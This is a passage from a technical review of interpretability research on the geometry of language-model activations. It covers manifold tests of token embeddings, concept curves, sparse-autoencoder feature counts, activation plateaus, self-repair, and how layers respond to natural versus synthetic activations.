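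Curvature can also bend the line. The growth rule holds only at distances below the manifold's *reach*, which is small if the surface turns sharply or nearly touches itself. (The reach of a circle is its radius.) Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If their estimates are too high, some of the rejections may only indicate a tightly curved manifold.

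Thickness also changes the slope. Suppose the tokens fill a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide. The number of tokens within radius $r$ grows as $r^2$ for radii around 0.1, but only as $r$ for radii around 10, because a circle that size already covers the strip's whole width. The slope falls from 2 to 1 and the test rejects a manifold, even though the strip is just a line with some noise, which the manifold hypothesis allows.

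Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a weaker hypothesis, the *fibre bundle*, in which every point of a base manifold carries a copy of the same small shape, the fibre. In the strip, the base runs along the length and the fibre across the width. They prove that around any point of a fibre bundle, the slope cannot rise as the radius grows, so a significant rise counts against this hypothesis too. The slope would rise, for example, around a token on a thin thread that leads into a ball, because small radii take in only the thread, with slope 1, and larger radii also take in the ball.

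| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 389 | 14 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 48 | 6 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 108 | 5 | 54 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four sets of embeddings is a manifold. Only about 0.1% of the tokens in each vocabulary fail the test, but a single irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold. However, the irregular points may not be real, because a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 rejections by chance in a vocabulary of 50,000 and about 32 in the smaller ones, which is close to the counts in the table.

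Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-value in each model's manifold test would have less than a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in the vocabulary. The fibre bundle results depend more on the correction. Without it, only one token, "Xan" in GPT-2, would stand out from chance.

A vocabulary with dense clusters could also fail the test because its density is uneven, even if its embeddings lay on a smooth manifold. The theorem behind the test applies as the radius shrinks to zero, where any smooth density looks constant, but real tokens are some distance apart, so the test has to use larger radii. Suppose a token on a straight line has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and another 1,000 between 1 and 2. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 100, which gives a slope of 6.7 on a one-dimensional set.

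The other evidence is that the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. The middle half of GPT-2's small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531, and Pythia's from 2 to 235. Estimates this high are unreliable, but GPT-2's also form at least three separate peaks, which noise around one true value would be unlikely to produce. Llemma's estimates are harder to believe because all three quartiles equal 4,096, its number of coordinates, which looks like a ceiling in the method.

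The irregular tokens are mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Several of those for which the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis have two grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor", or complete a word with two senses, as "aunder" does in "launder". Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause the irregularities. But Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies and largely different irregular tokens, so training must matter too. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they leave that experiment to future work.

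### From input embeddings to deeper activations

The test covers only the embeddings that enter the first layer. Robinson and colleagues argue that irregularities there will usually survive to the output. Suppose the embeddings lie within a manifold of dimension $D$ in a $d$-dimensional space, and the model reads $w$ tokens. They prove that if one collects $m$ output tokens, with

$$\frac{2wD}{d}<m\le w,$$

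then a generic transformer maps the set of possible prompts to its outputs without merging or tearing it, so any irregular point remains irregular. For Mistral, with $D=48$ and both $w$ and $d$ equal to 4,096, 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, the small-radius estimate of 389 would require 1,038 tokens, more than its context of 1,024, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem is about many outputs taken together, and a trained transformer need not behave like a generic one. A single layer can remove an irregularity, as projecting the letter V onto a horizontal line removes its corner, or create one, as when it bends a circle into a figure eight. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares the embeddings and hidden states of a language model with about 150,000 tokens. The embeddings had a far lower dimension than random vectors in the same space, but their dimension differed from that of the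 hidden states, many of which are unlike any embedding.

There is less evidence about the shape of deeper activations, and it is mixed. Mabrok found uniformly low curvature in all six models from the earlier dimension measurements and takes this as a sign of a smooth manifold. But low curvature doesn't rule out junctions. Two flat sheets that cross have no curvature away from the crossing, but their union is not a manifold. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found clusters of different local dimension in the internal states of a game-playing network. The dimension was higher near the game's goals and in complex situations where the network's choice of action seemed uncertain. If this holds for language models, averaging the dimension over all activations hides differences between them.

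### Alternatives to a single manifold

Activations might form separate clusters. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs could place their activations in two balls with a gap between them. The average of a cat activation and a dog activation then lies in the gap. If both balls have the same dimension, the pair is still a manifold, though a disconnected one.

A *stratified space* consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined together. A flag on a very thin pole is one example. The cloth has dimension 2, the pole has dimension 1, and the neighbourhood of the point where the bare pole meets the cloth looks like neither a line nor a plane.

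Mackey and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis implies a particular stratified space. If an activation is a sum of at most $k$ concept directions with positive coefficients, each choice of $k$ concepts gives a $k$-dimensional *cone* with its tip at the origin, and different cones share faces. With three perpendicular concepts and $k=2$, the cones are the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room. Activations with two active concepts lie on the floor or a wall, and those with one lie on an edge. With a fourth concept, three cones meet at each edge, like pages at the spine of a book, and no smooth map can flatten them into one sheet.

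In such a space, adding any amount of an inactive concept moves the activation off its current cone, but may move it onto another natural cone. Adding a sports concept to the activation for "Paris" might produce a state that is common in articles about the Olympics. Other combinations never occur in text. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

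An activation might also be a sum of points from several small manifolds, one for each concept present. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use this as a working model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, without claiming that networks fit it exactly. Suppose the weekday traces a circle in two coordinates and the temperature traces a line segment in a third. Activations for prompts that mention both then lie on a cylinder, while those for prompts that mention only one lie on the circle or the segment. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which each small manifold is a ray from the origin.

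The last alternative is a *patchwork of local Gaussians*, like a circle covered by a dozen thin ellipses laid end to end. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit activations with a model of this kind, a mixture of factor analysers. It describes an activation in region $j$ as

$$x=\mu_j+W_jz+\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_j$ are the ten directions in which it mainly extends, $z$ is the position along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise in every coordinate. They trained twelve such models, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model used 100 million residual-stream activations.

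Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in various contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three, so a concept like emotion may extend over several regions.

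Shafran and colleagues also tested which part of this description the model uses, by patching parts of activations from one prompt into another. In Gemma, patching in the region centres alone was enough to transfer which continent a place belongs to, with 86% accuracy. Leaving out the directions within regions cut accuracy from 80% to 39% when transferring the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

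However, the fit is not evidence that regions are ten-dimensional. Replacing each activation with the nearest cluster centre, using as many centres as the model has regions, gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the full model's squared error. Adding ten local directions thus removes only about a quarter to a third of the error that centres leave, so most of the variation within a region lies in other directions. Shafran and colleagues chose ten partly to limit the compute needed for training. With enough regions, a mixture of Gaussians can also fit nearly any distribution, even one with no underlying manifold.

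### Curves for single concepts

The clearest pictures of manifolds in language models show single concepts. Engels and colleagues used an SAE to isolate the parts of Mistral 7B's activations that represent weekdays and months, and each set formed a circle in a two-dimensional plot. Modell and colleagues plotted the same data in three dimensions and found that the loops also bend up and down along the third dimension. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in almost perfect chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99).

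Modell and colleagues explain such curves in two steps. First, they assume that the vectors change continuously with the value of a concept and that different values have different vectors. The set of vectors must then have the same topology as the concept, so years give an open curve and weekdays give a loop.

Second, bending the curve allows later layers to compute more with linear operations. If activations represent a value $z$ along a straight line, a linear readout can compute $3z+2$ but not $z^2$. If $z$ and $z^2$ are separate coordinates, the activations trace a parabola, and a linear readout can compute any quadratic function of $z$. Similarly, if the days of the week lie along a straight line, a linear readout is always greatest at one end and can't peak at Wednesday, but if they lie on a circle, it can peak at any day.

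This shows why curves would be useful to a network, and Modell and colleagues assume as a working hypothesis that training produces them. Bhalla and colleagues start from earlier work that traces the curves to symmetries in the statistics of text. The two explanations are compatible because the first concerns what the network can compute and the second describes its training data.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for more of these shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote template sentences, such as one that gives the day's temperature, then varied the value and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations formed a line for temperatures, another for ages, a loop for weekdays, a helix for 199 different years, and a bowl-shaped surface for about 900 colours.

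To check that these shapes affect the model's behaviour, they divided each concept's range into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They then moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. The model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly along the way. For temperature, the words ranged from "freezing" to "burning". So later layers respond to position along the curve. This check alone doesn't show that the curve is special, because a path cutting across it might also give smooth changes.

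Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAEs capture these shapes only in pieces. Five kinds of SAE used more features for each shape than the shape's dimension required, and many of those features were active on only part of the shape. On the helix of years, some features tracked the decade and others tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes the same problem in a toy example, where an SAE can reconstruct a circle better by using more features to cover it.

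These results don't establish that activations as a whole lie on a manifold. A template that varies only the temperature has one degree of freedom, so the activations of any network that responds smoothly to it will trace a curve, even if its activations on other text fill every available dimension. The informative findings are the curve's shape, such as the closed loop of weekdays, and its effect on the output.

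Researchers also hold the rest of the sentence fixed, or use an SAE to discard everything except the weekday, and then plot only the two or three directions with the most variance. The parts they leave out could have any shape. If fifty concepts each trace an independent circle in its own plane, and all fifty are always present, the circles sum to a 50-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. If different inputs contain different concepts, the sum is a stratified space with pieces of many different dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues describe their own use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

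### Many features, few dimensions

SAEs find tens of thousands of features, while most dimension estimates for language models are in the tens. Both numbers can be right, because local dimension depends on how many features are active at once. If an activation combines 20 of 30,000 concepts, small changes in their strengths move it in only 20 directions. Other text activates other concepts, so the cones formed by these combinations can together span all 4,096 dimensions of the activation space, even though each cone has only 20. The local dimension should equal the number of active features, except that a curved feature adds as many dimensions as it has itself, and a feature with a fixed strength adds none.

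Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated how many features are active by training SAEs that use different numbers of features per token. For each SAE, they measured how much the feature directions overlap by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs, which is zero when the directions are all perpendicular. In toy data with 11 active features on average, the overlap was lowest when the SAE also used 11. When it used fewer, it merged concepts that tend to occur together. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once the SAE used fewer than about 200 features per token, and the features also worked best for classifying text at around that number.

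The figure of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap stayed nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust their method more for ruling out low values than for finding an exact one. Still, the figure suggests that many published SAEs, which often use fewer than 100 features per token, use too few.

The figure of 200 active features is ten times the measured dimension of about 20. Part of the gap is probably sampling error, since by the earlier approximation TwoNN would return only about 70 for 1,800 points from a round, 200-dimensional cloud. That is still well above the values of around 20 that Mabrok measured, although in different models.

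Unequal strengths could account for much of the rest. If the variances of 200 coefficients fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/200, their participation ratio would be only 21, and the nearest-neighbour estimate would also drop well below 70. The count of 200 may also be too high, since SAEs can split one curved concept among several features that are active together.

A nearest-neighbour estimate describes a single cone only if the neighbours have the same active features. Mixing cones would also tend to widen the gap by raising the estimate above the number of active features. For example, two activations with 200 active features each, and none in common, can differ in 400 directions. Mackey and colleagues saw such mixing in a small network trained to add numbers and reconstruct sparse inputs. Their estimates of tangent directions from neighbouring activations were noisy because some neighbours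 came from other pieces of the space.

The two numbers can therefore be reconciled, but mainly by assuming that most of the 200 active features vary little. Testing this assumption would require measuring both numbers on the same activations. If it is right, natural activations vary in about 200 directions around a typical point, and later layers were trained on variation in all of them, though only over short distances in most.

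## How later layers respond to small changes in an activation

One can test how later layers respond to changes in an activation by moving it small and large distances and running the rest of the network. In most language models tested so far, the output barely changes at first as the distance grows, then changes abruptly.

### From one activation to another

The basic experiment uses two prompts that differ only in the last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". After the first layer, the two runs differ only in the last token's activation. The experimenter computes a series of vectors between these two activations, puts each in turn in place of the original, and records the output $x$ of the later layers. If $A$ and $B$ are the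 outputs of the two unmodified runs, the relative distance is

$$\frac{\lVert x-A\rVert}{\lVert x-A\rVert+\lVert x-B\rVert}.$$

It is 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$. If the output moved from $A$ to $B$ in a straight line at constant speed, the plot would be a diagonal line.

For many pairs, the curve instead stays near 0 for the first part of the path, climbs steeply somewhere in the middle, and stays near 1 for the rest. The flat stretches are *activation plateaus*, and the climb between them is a boundary. Any explanation of the plateaus also explains the steep climb. If the relative distance hardly changes over the first and last 40% of the path, it has to rise from near 0 to near 1 in the remaining 20%, at an average slope of about 5.

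Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) first found plateaus in GPT-2 small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, they rotated the last token's activation in random directions while keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested a prediction about *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each active concept then adds a little noise to the readings of many others, and the network needs to suppress this noise before it builds up over the layers. A threshold would suppress it. If neurons respond to a concept only when its reading exceeds 0.3, a change that adds 0.05 to the reading of each of a thousand inactive concepts has no effect. A change of the same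 length along one concept's direction adds about 1.6 to that concept's reading, which exceeds the threshold.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the interpolation on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight with random weights and became sharper over training. Larger models had sharper curves. For OLMo-7B, they also took a plane through three natural activations and coloured each point according to which of the three activations' outputs its own output resembled. The colours blended smoothly before training, but after 2.75 trillion tokens they formed solid patches, which the paper calls *stable regions*, with thin borders between them.

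These regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a network of ReLU-like neurons. Within one piece, no neuron switches on or off, so the network computes a linear function. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (the units that switch its neurons on and off) had changed sign by the end of an interpolation that typically crossed only one boundary between regions. A plateau therefore contains many linear pieces, across which the output changes slowly.

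It is less clear what the regions correspond to. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves for similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they take as a sign that similar prompts share a region. But they divide each curve by its final height, which hides how much the output changed in total. In their larger sample, the pairs of prompts with the straightest curves consistently shared a final token, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After a single layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so the regions at that depth may have more to do with tokens than with meanings. Inserting the vectors after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

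### Which parts of the network produce plateaus

In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus to particular parts of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They first measured the relative distance at every layer after the insertion, instead of only at the output. Each further layer flattened the ends of the curve and steepened the middle. Inserting the vectors later had the opposite effect. They then moved both the insertion and the measurement, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. Early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones, but the number of layers crossed mattered most.

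Many layers that each have a weak effect can together produce a sharp boundary. Suppose each layer turns a relative distance $t$ into $3t^2-2t^3$, a gentle S-shaped curve that leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged. Three layers then move a point at 0.25 to 0.16, then 0.07, then 0.01. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and 3.4 after three.

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. To separate their effects, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of every attention block at its average over the interpolation, so that any remaining variation had to come from the MLP blocks. The curves hardly changed. When they fixed the MLP blocks instead, the plateaus disappeared.

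This result could have been different, because attention can in principle produce plateaus. Attention turns scores into weights with a softmax, which for two tokens whose scores differ by $s$ gives one of them the weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$. As $s$ rises steadily from −6 to 6, the weight stays below 0.05 for the first quarter of the range and above 0.95 for the last quarter. However, the experiment limits attention's role, because it changes only the last token's activation and no later token can attend to it. A change to an earlier token could affect the prediction only through attention, so plateaus might look different there.

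LayerNorm, which rescales the activation before each block, was another possible cause. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and got almost identical curves. But the model was originally trained with LayerNorm, so it may have kept behavior it would not have learned if trained without it from the start.

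Finally, they computed the Jacobian of each MLP block, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the block's output responds to a small change in its input. The Jacobian's overall size peaked at the same point in the interpolation as the output's rate of change, and the number of neurons switching on or off per unit of distance also rose there. In later layers the peak was narrower, partly because earlier layers had already moved most of the interpolated points away from the boundary.

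Shinkle and Heimersheim did all this work in one fairly old model, largely on example prompts. Results from newer models provide some support. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. These include Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.

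### Layers that cancel earlier layers

Other experiments remove part of a network's computation and check whether the rest compensates, an effect called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

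Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If removing a head lowers this number to $S'$, all the other contributions to the score grow:

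$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}.$$

With a score of 15, $\Delta_{\text{head}}=-0.5$ and $S/S'=1.02$, the score falls by only 0.21. This is almost 60% less than 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest of self-repair isn't a reaction to damage either. In each of four models, they identified the one or two neurons that carry over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They then moved those neurons' values in steps towards the values they take on a matching statement of the opposite kind. The contribution of a downstream unit $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line,

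$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the unmodified model and −1 after a full swap. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope works against the signal all the time. When the signal goes, so does the opposition, which looks like repair to anyone who compares only the states before and after.

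Most of the evidence for this comes from one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on identifying a sentence's indirect object. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Standing opposition may still not explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The standing suppression almost disappeared, while the net contribution of backup heads rose.

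Layers also oppose each other in an unmodified network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The similarities for adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some were as low as −0.4. They would be zero or positive if layers only added new information. If both contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

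The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. MLP blocks do most of the cancelling. Each tends to oppose the attention block before it and the previous layer's MLP block, while attention blocks tend to reinforce one another.

To check that the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the first layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the scaled contribution. When they removed the contribution, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in its direction instead of against it.

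Patrawala and colleagues also examined which parts of the previous layer's contribution a layer cancels, using the symmetric part of the layer's Jacobian. If an eigenvector of this matrix has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies the component of a small change along that direction by about $1+\lambda$. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore means the layer removes that component, while 0.5 means the component grows by half. For the fifty directions with the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution, which together account for at least 15% of its variance, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5. For pairs of layers without the opposition, they clustered near zero.

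Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer deletes the ones that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete the first two. They don't test this. If they are right, the network regularly writes the deleted content on natural text, so its deletion is weak evidence of how later layers respond to vectors that never occur.

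Self-repair and cancellation are also unlikely to cause plateaus. If the later layers respond in exact proportion to a change, the output moves from $A$ to $B$ at constant speed and the curve is a diagonal, however strong the cancellation. A plateau requires a small change to have a disproportionately small effect, but Ahmad et al. and Patrawala et al. measured responses that are close to linear within the normal range. GPT-2 also has clear plateaus without any systematic opposition between adjacent layers.

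### Error correction or ordinary competence

Plateaus may need no explanation beyond the fact that the model predicts text well. When the same exam question follows different sets of worked examples, the activations at the end of the prompts will be close together but not identical, and the right answer will be the same. A model whose output changed a lot with these small differences would often be wrong. So any model that predicts text well must have outputs that stay fairly constant around natural activations, whether or not it uses superposition.

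This would also explain why plateaus are absent before training and sharper in larger models, which predict better. These findings therefore don't favour learned error correction over ordinary competence at prediction. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that there "may just be trivial explanations" for their results.

Competence explains why a model should be insensitive to small variations, but not how. The freezing experiment traces the insensitivity to the MLP blocks, which is compatible with both the competence view and the error-correction view. The two views differ on what should happen off the manifold. To predict well, a model needs flatness only in the directions and over the distances in which natural activations vary. Error correction would extend that flatness to directions in which they hardly vary, and would remove the displacement rather than just make the model insensitive to it.

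The 40° rotation is weaker evidence for error correction than it first appears. It moves the activation by 68% of its length in a random direction, which rewording a prompt is unlikely to do. But in 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps by only 3.6% with any particular direction that the later layers read, so the push changes a single reading by only about 2.5% of the activation's length. (Heimersheim and Mendel matched their random directions to the covariance of real activations, which makes the overlap larger for the directions that vary most.) A better test would estimate the tangent directions around an activation and compare pushes of equal length along them and perpendicular to them. A flat response along the tangent directions alone would suggest competence, while a flat response in the perpendicular directions as well would be evidence for error correction.

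The relative distance also can't show whether a displacement has been removed. Suppose the two inserted vectors are 1 apart, and the later layers preserve this difference but also add one of two vectors, 9 apart in the same direction, depending on which side of the midpoint the inserted vector is on. A quarter of the way along, the output is 0.25 from $A$ and 9.75 from $B$. The relative distance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.025, which looks like a plateau, although the whole displacement remains. Showing correction would require finding that the absolute distance to the undisturbed run shrinks from layer to layer.

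Direct measurements of how much layers stretch small changes give mixed results. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimates the largest factor by which each layer's residual block stretches a small change. In GPT-2 Medium, this factor falls from about 18 in the first layer to 0.75 in layer 20. In Pythia-410M, it comes close to 1 only in layers 6 to 12 and is well above 1 in most later layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) finds that training makes Pythia's layers stretch changes more, although the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned.

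Later layers could still correct small changes, because the largest factor describes only the most sensitive direction. A layer that stretches one direction tenfold and halves 999 others shrinks a typical random push to 59% of its length. Patrawala and colleagues found that about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative in Llama 3.1 8B, so a layer may well slightly oppose changes in most directions while amplifying them in a few. A plateau is therefore best understood as a region that later layers stretch less than its surroundings, whether or not they shrink it in absolute terms.

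The threshold explanation predicts that a push along a single concept's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long push spread over several concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test this, but they acknowledge that plateaus could instead come from a general tendency to return activations to a manifold, without thresholds for individual concepts.

### What lies between two natural activations

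Interpolation curves combine two questions that would be better studied separately. Near the ends, they show how the network responds to small displacements from a natural activation. In the middle, they show how it responds to a vector that may be unlike any natural activation, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies off the circle. No token is halfway between "very" and "in", so training did little to constrain the output there. The output has to change from one prediction to the other somewhere in between, but the training data may not determine where.

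Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the vector's length natural. Without this adjustment, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as they are. The vector's direction can still be unnatural. In the large sample from Janiak and colleagues, even the far end of the path may be unnatural, because they inserted the last token's activation from one passage into an unrelated passage. That activation occurs naturally in its original passage, but no text produces it in the new context.

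Finlayson and colleagues find a sharp boundary between pairs of natural activations but not between pairs of synthetic ones with similar statistics, so interpolating between any two points isn't enough to produce one. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations through a series of averages for rising temperatures, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This could be because their path stayed closer to natural activations or because temperature varies continuously. To separate these explanations, one could take pairs of prompts that do show a boundary and compare the straight path between their activations with one that passes through as many natural activations as possible. If the jump persists on the second path, it reflects a distinction the model makes between real inputs. If it disappears, it was caused by the straight path crossing a region without natural activations.

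## How layers treat natural and artificial activations differently

Later layers respond differently to activations computed from text than to synthetic vectors, even when both have the same mean, variances and correlations. The missing boundary between pairs of synthetic vectors was one example. Researchers could use these differences to detect when an edited activation has become unnatural, without knowing the shape of the natural region.

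### Vectors assembled from SAE features

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build realistic activations for GPT-2 small out of SAE features. If an activation is only a sum of a few feature directions, any plausible selection of features should produce a vector that later layers process like a real one. They replaced the active features in a real activation with others and kept the original strengths. One version drew the replacements at random. A "frequency-matched" version used features that are active about as often as the originals. A "structured" version also copied how closely each feature's direction aligned with that of the strongest feature. For comparison, they sampled vectors from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations.

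They first pushed real activations towards each kind of vector in 100 steps of length 0.5. (A typical activation has length 56.) On average, the output changed fastest at step 41 when the target was another real activation, step 43 for a structured vector, step 50 for a frequency-matched vector and step 52 for a Gaussian vector. Structured vectors therefore had almost the same effect as real activations in this test.

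Much of that success came from the structured vectors lying closer to the starting points. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target, even vectors made from randomly drawn features matched real ones about as well as the structured vectors did.

They then started from the constructed vectors and moved them towards Gaussian points. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The structured vectors' plateaus were no flatter than those of Gaussian vectors, and the frequency-matched vectors' plateaus were less flat. SAE reconstruction error explained little of this. A plateau therefore depends on something these construction methods leave out, and the obvious candidate is which features occur together in real text. The experiment covered only one layer of one small model.

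### A circle through an activation

Finlayson and colleagues made a similar comparison in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They take an activation $x$ and a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1, and draw a circle around the origin that passes through $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert\left(\hat{x}\cos\theta+u\sin\theta\right),\qquad \hat{x}=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

At 0° this is the activation itself, at 90° it is a perpendicular vector of the same length, and at 180° it is $-x$. Passing every point through one or more layers $f$ gives a closed loop $\eta(\theta)=f(\gamma(\theta))$. Finlayson and colleagues measure two things along it:

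- *Norm growth* is $\lVert\eta(\theta)\rVert/\lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert$, the factor by which the layers lengthen the vector.
- *Speed* is $\lVert d\eta/d\theta\rVert$, the rate at which the output moves as the angle changes. Where it is low, the layers pack neighbouring points together relative to the rest of the circle, so a dip in speed marks a basin.

They chose a circle because it keeps the vector's length fixed. Each block normalises its input, so its output hardly depends on the input vector's length. Far along a straight line, the vector would be very long and the layers would add a nearly constant vector to it, which would swamp any other effect.

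One experiment compared natural activations, taken from random positions in web text, with three kinds of synthetic vector. *Norm-matched* vectors have random directions and realistic lengths. *Shuffled* vectors take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the values of each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. *Gaussian* vectors have the same mean and covariance as natural activations, so they keep the correlations between pairs of coordinates but no more complicated structure.

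A Gaussian vector can match the covariance of natural activations and still be far from a curved manifold. For example, points spread evenly around the unit circle have mean zero and variance ½ in each coordinate. A Gaussian with these statistics forms a round blob, and only about 15% of its points lie within 0.1 of the circle.

### Layers that shorten synthetic vectors

In most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, norm growth has a dip around a natural activation, where it is modest, and is much higher further along the circle. The activation is often on a small bump at the bottom of the dip. Norm-matched vectors fall outside the dip. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors fall inside it but mostly miss the bump, and many layers shorten them.

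A threshold on norm growth can therefore separate natural activations from synthetic ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation ranks above a randomly chosen synthetic one, where 0.5 is chance. Against Gaussian vectors, the best of the 13 to 15 layers in each model reached 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Some other layers did far worse, scoring 0.56 at layer 31 in Llama, 0.62 at layer 4 in Qwen, and chance in Qwen's last layer.

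The shortening is more informative than the scores. If a block adds $\Delta$ to the activation, then

$$\lVert x+\Delta\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+2\,x\cdot\Delta+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $x$ gives a shorter vector only if the cosine between them is below $-\lVert\Delta\rVert/(2\lVert x\rVert)$. If $\Delta$ is 30% as long as $x$, the cosine must be below −0.15. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically around 0.016 in magnitude, so this essentially never happens by chance, and the layers must be subtracting part of the synthetic vector.

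A mismatch in length could explain some of the separation between natural and Gaussian activations, but not a factor below 1. A few extremely long natural activations would inflate the covariance and make Gaussian vectors longer than typical natural ones, so the same addition would lengthen them by a smaller factor. However, an addition shortens a vector only if it points partly in the opposite direction.

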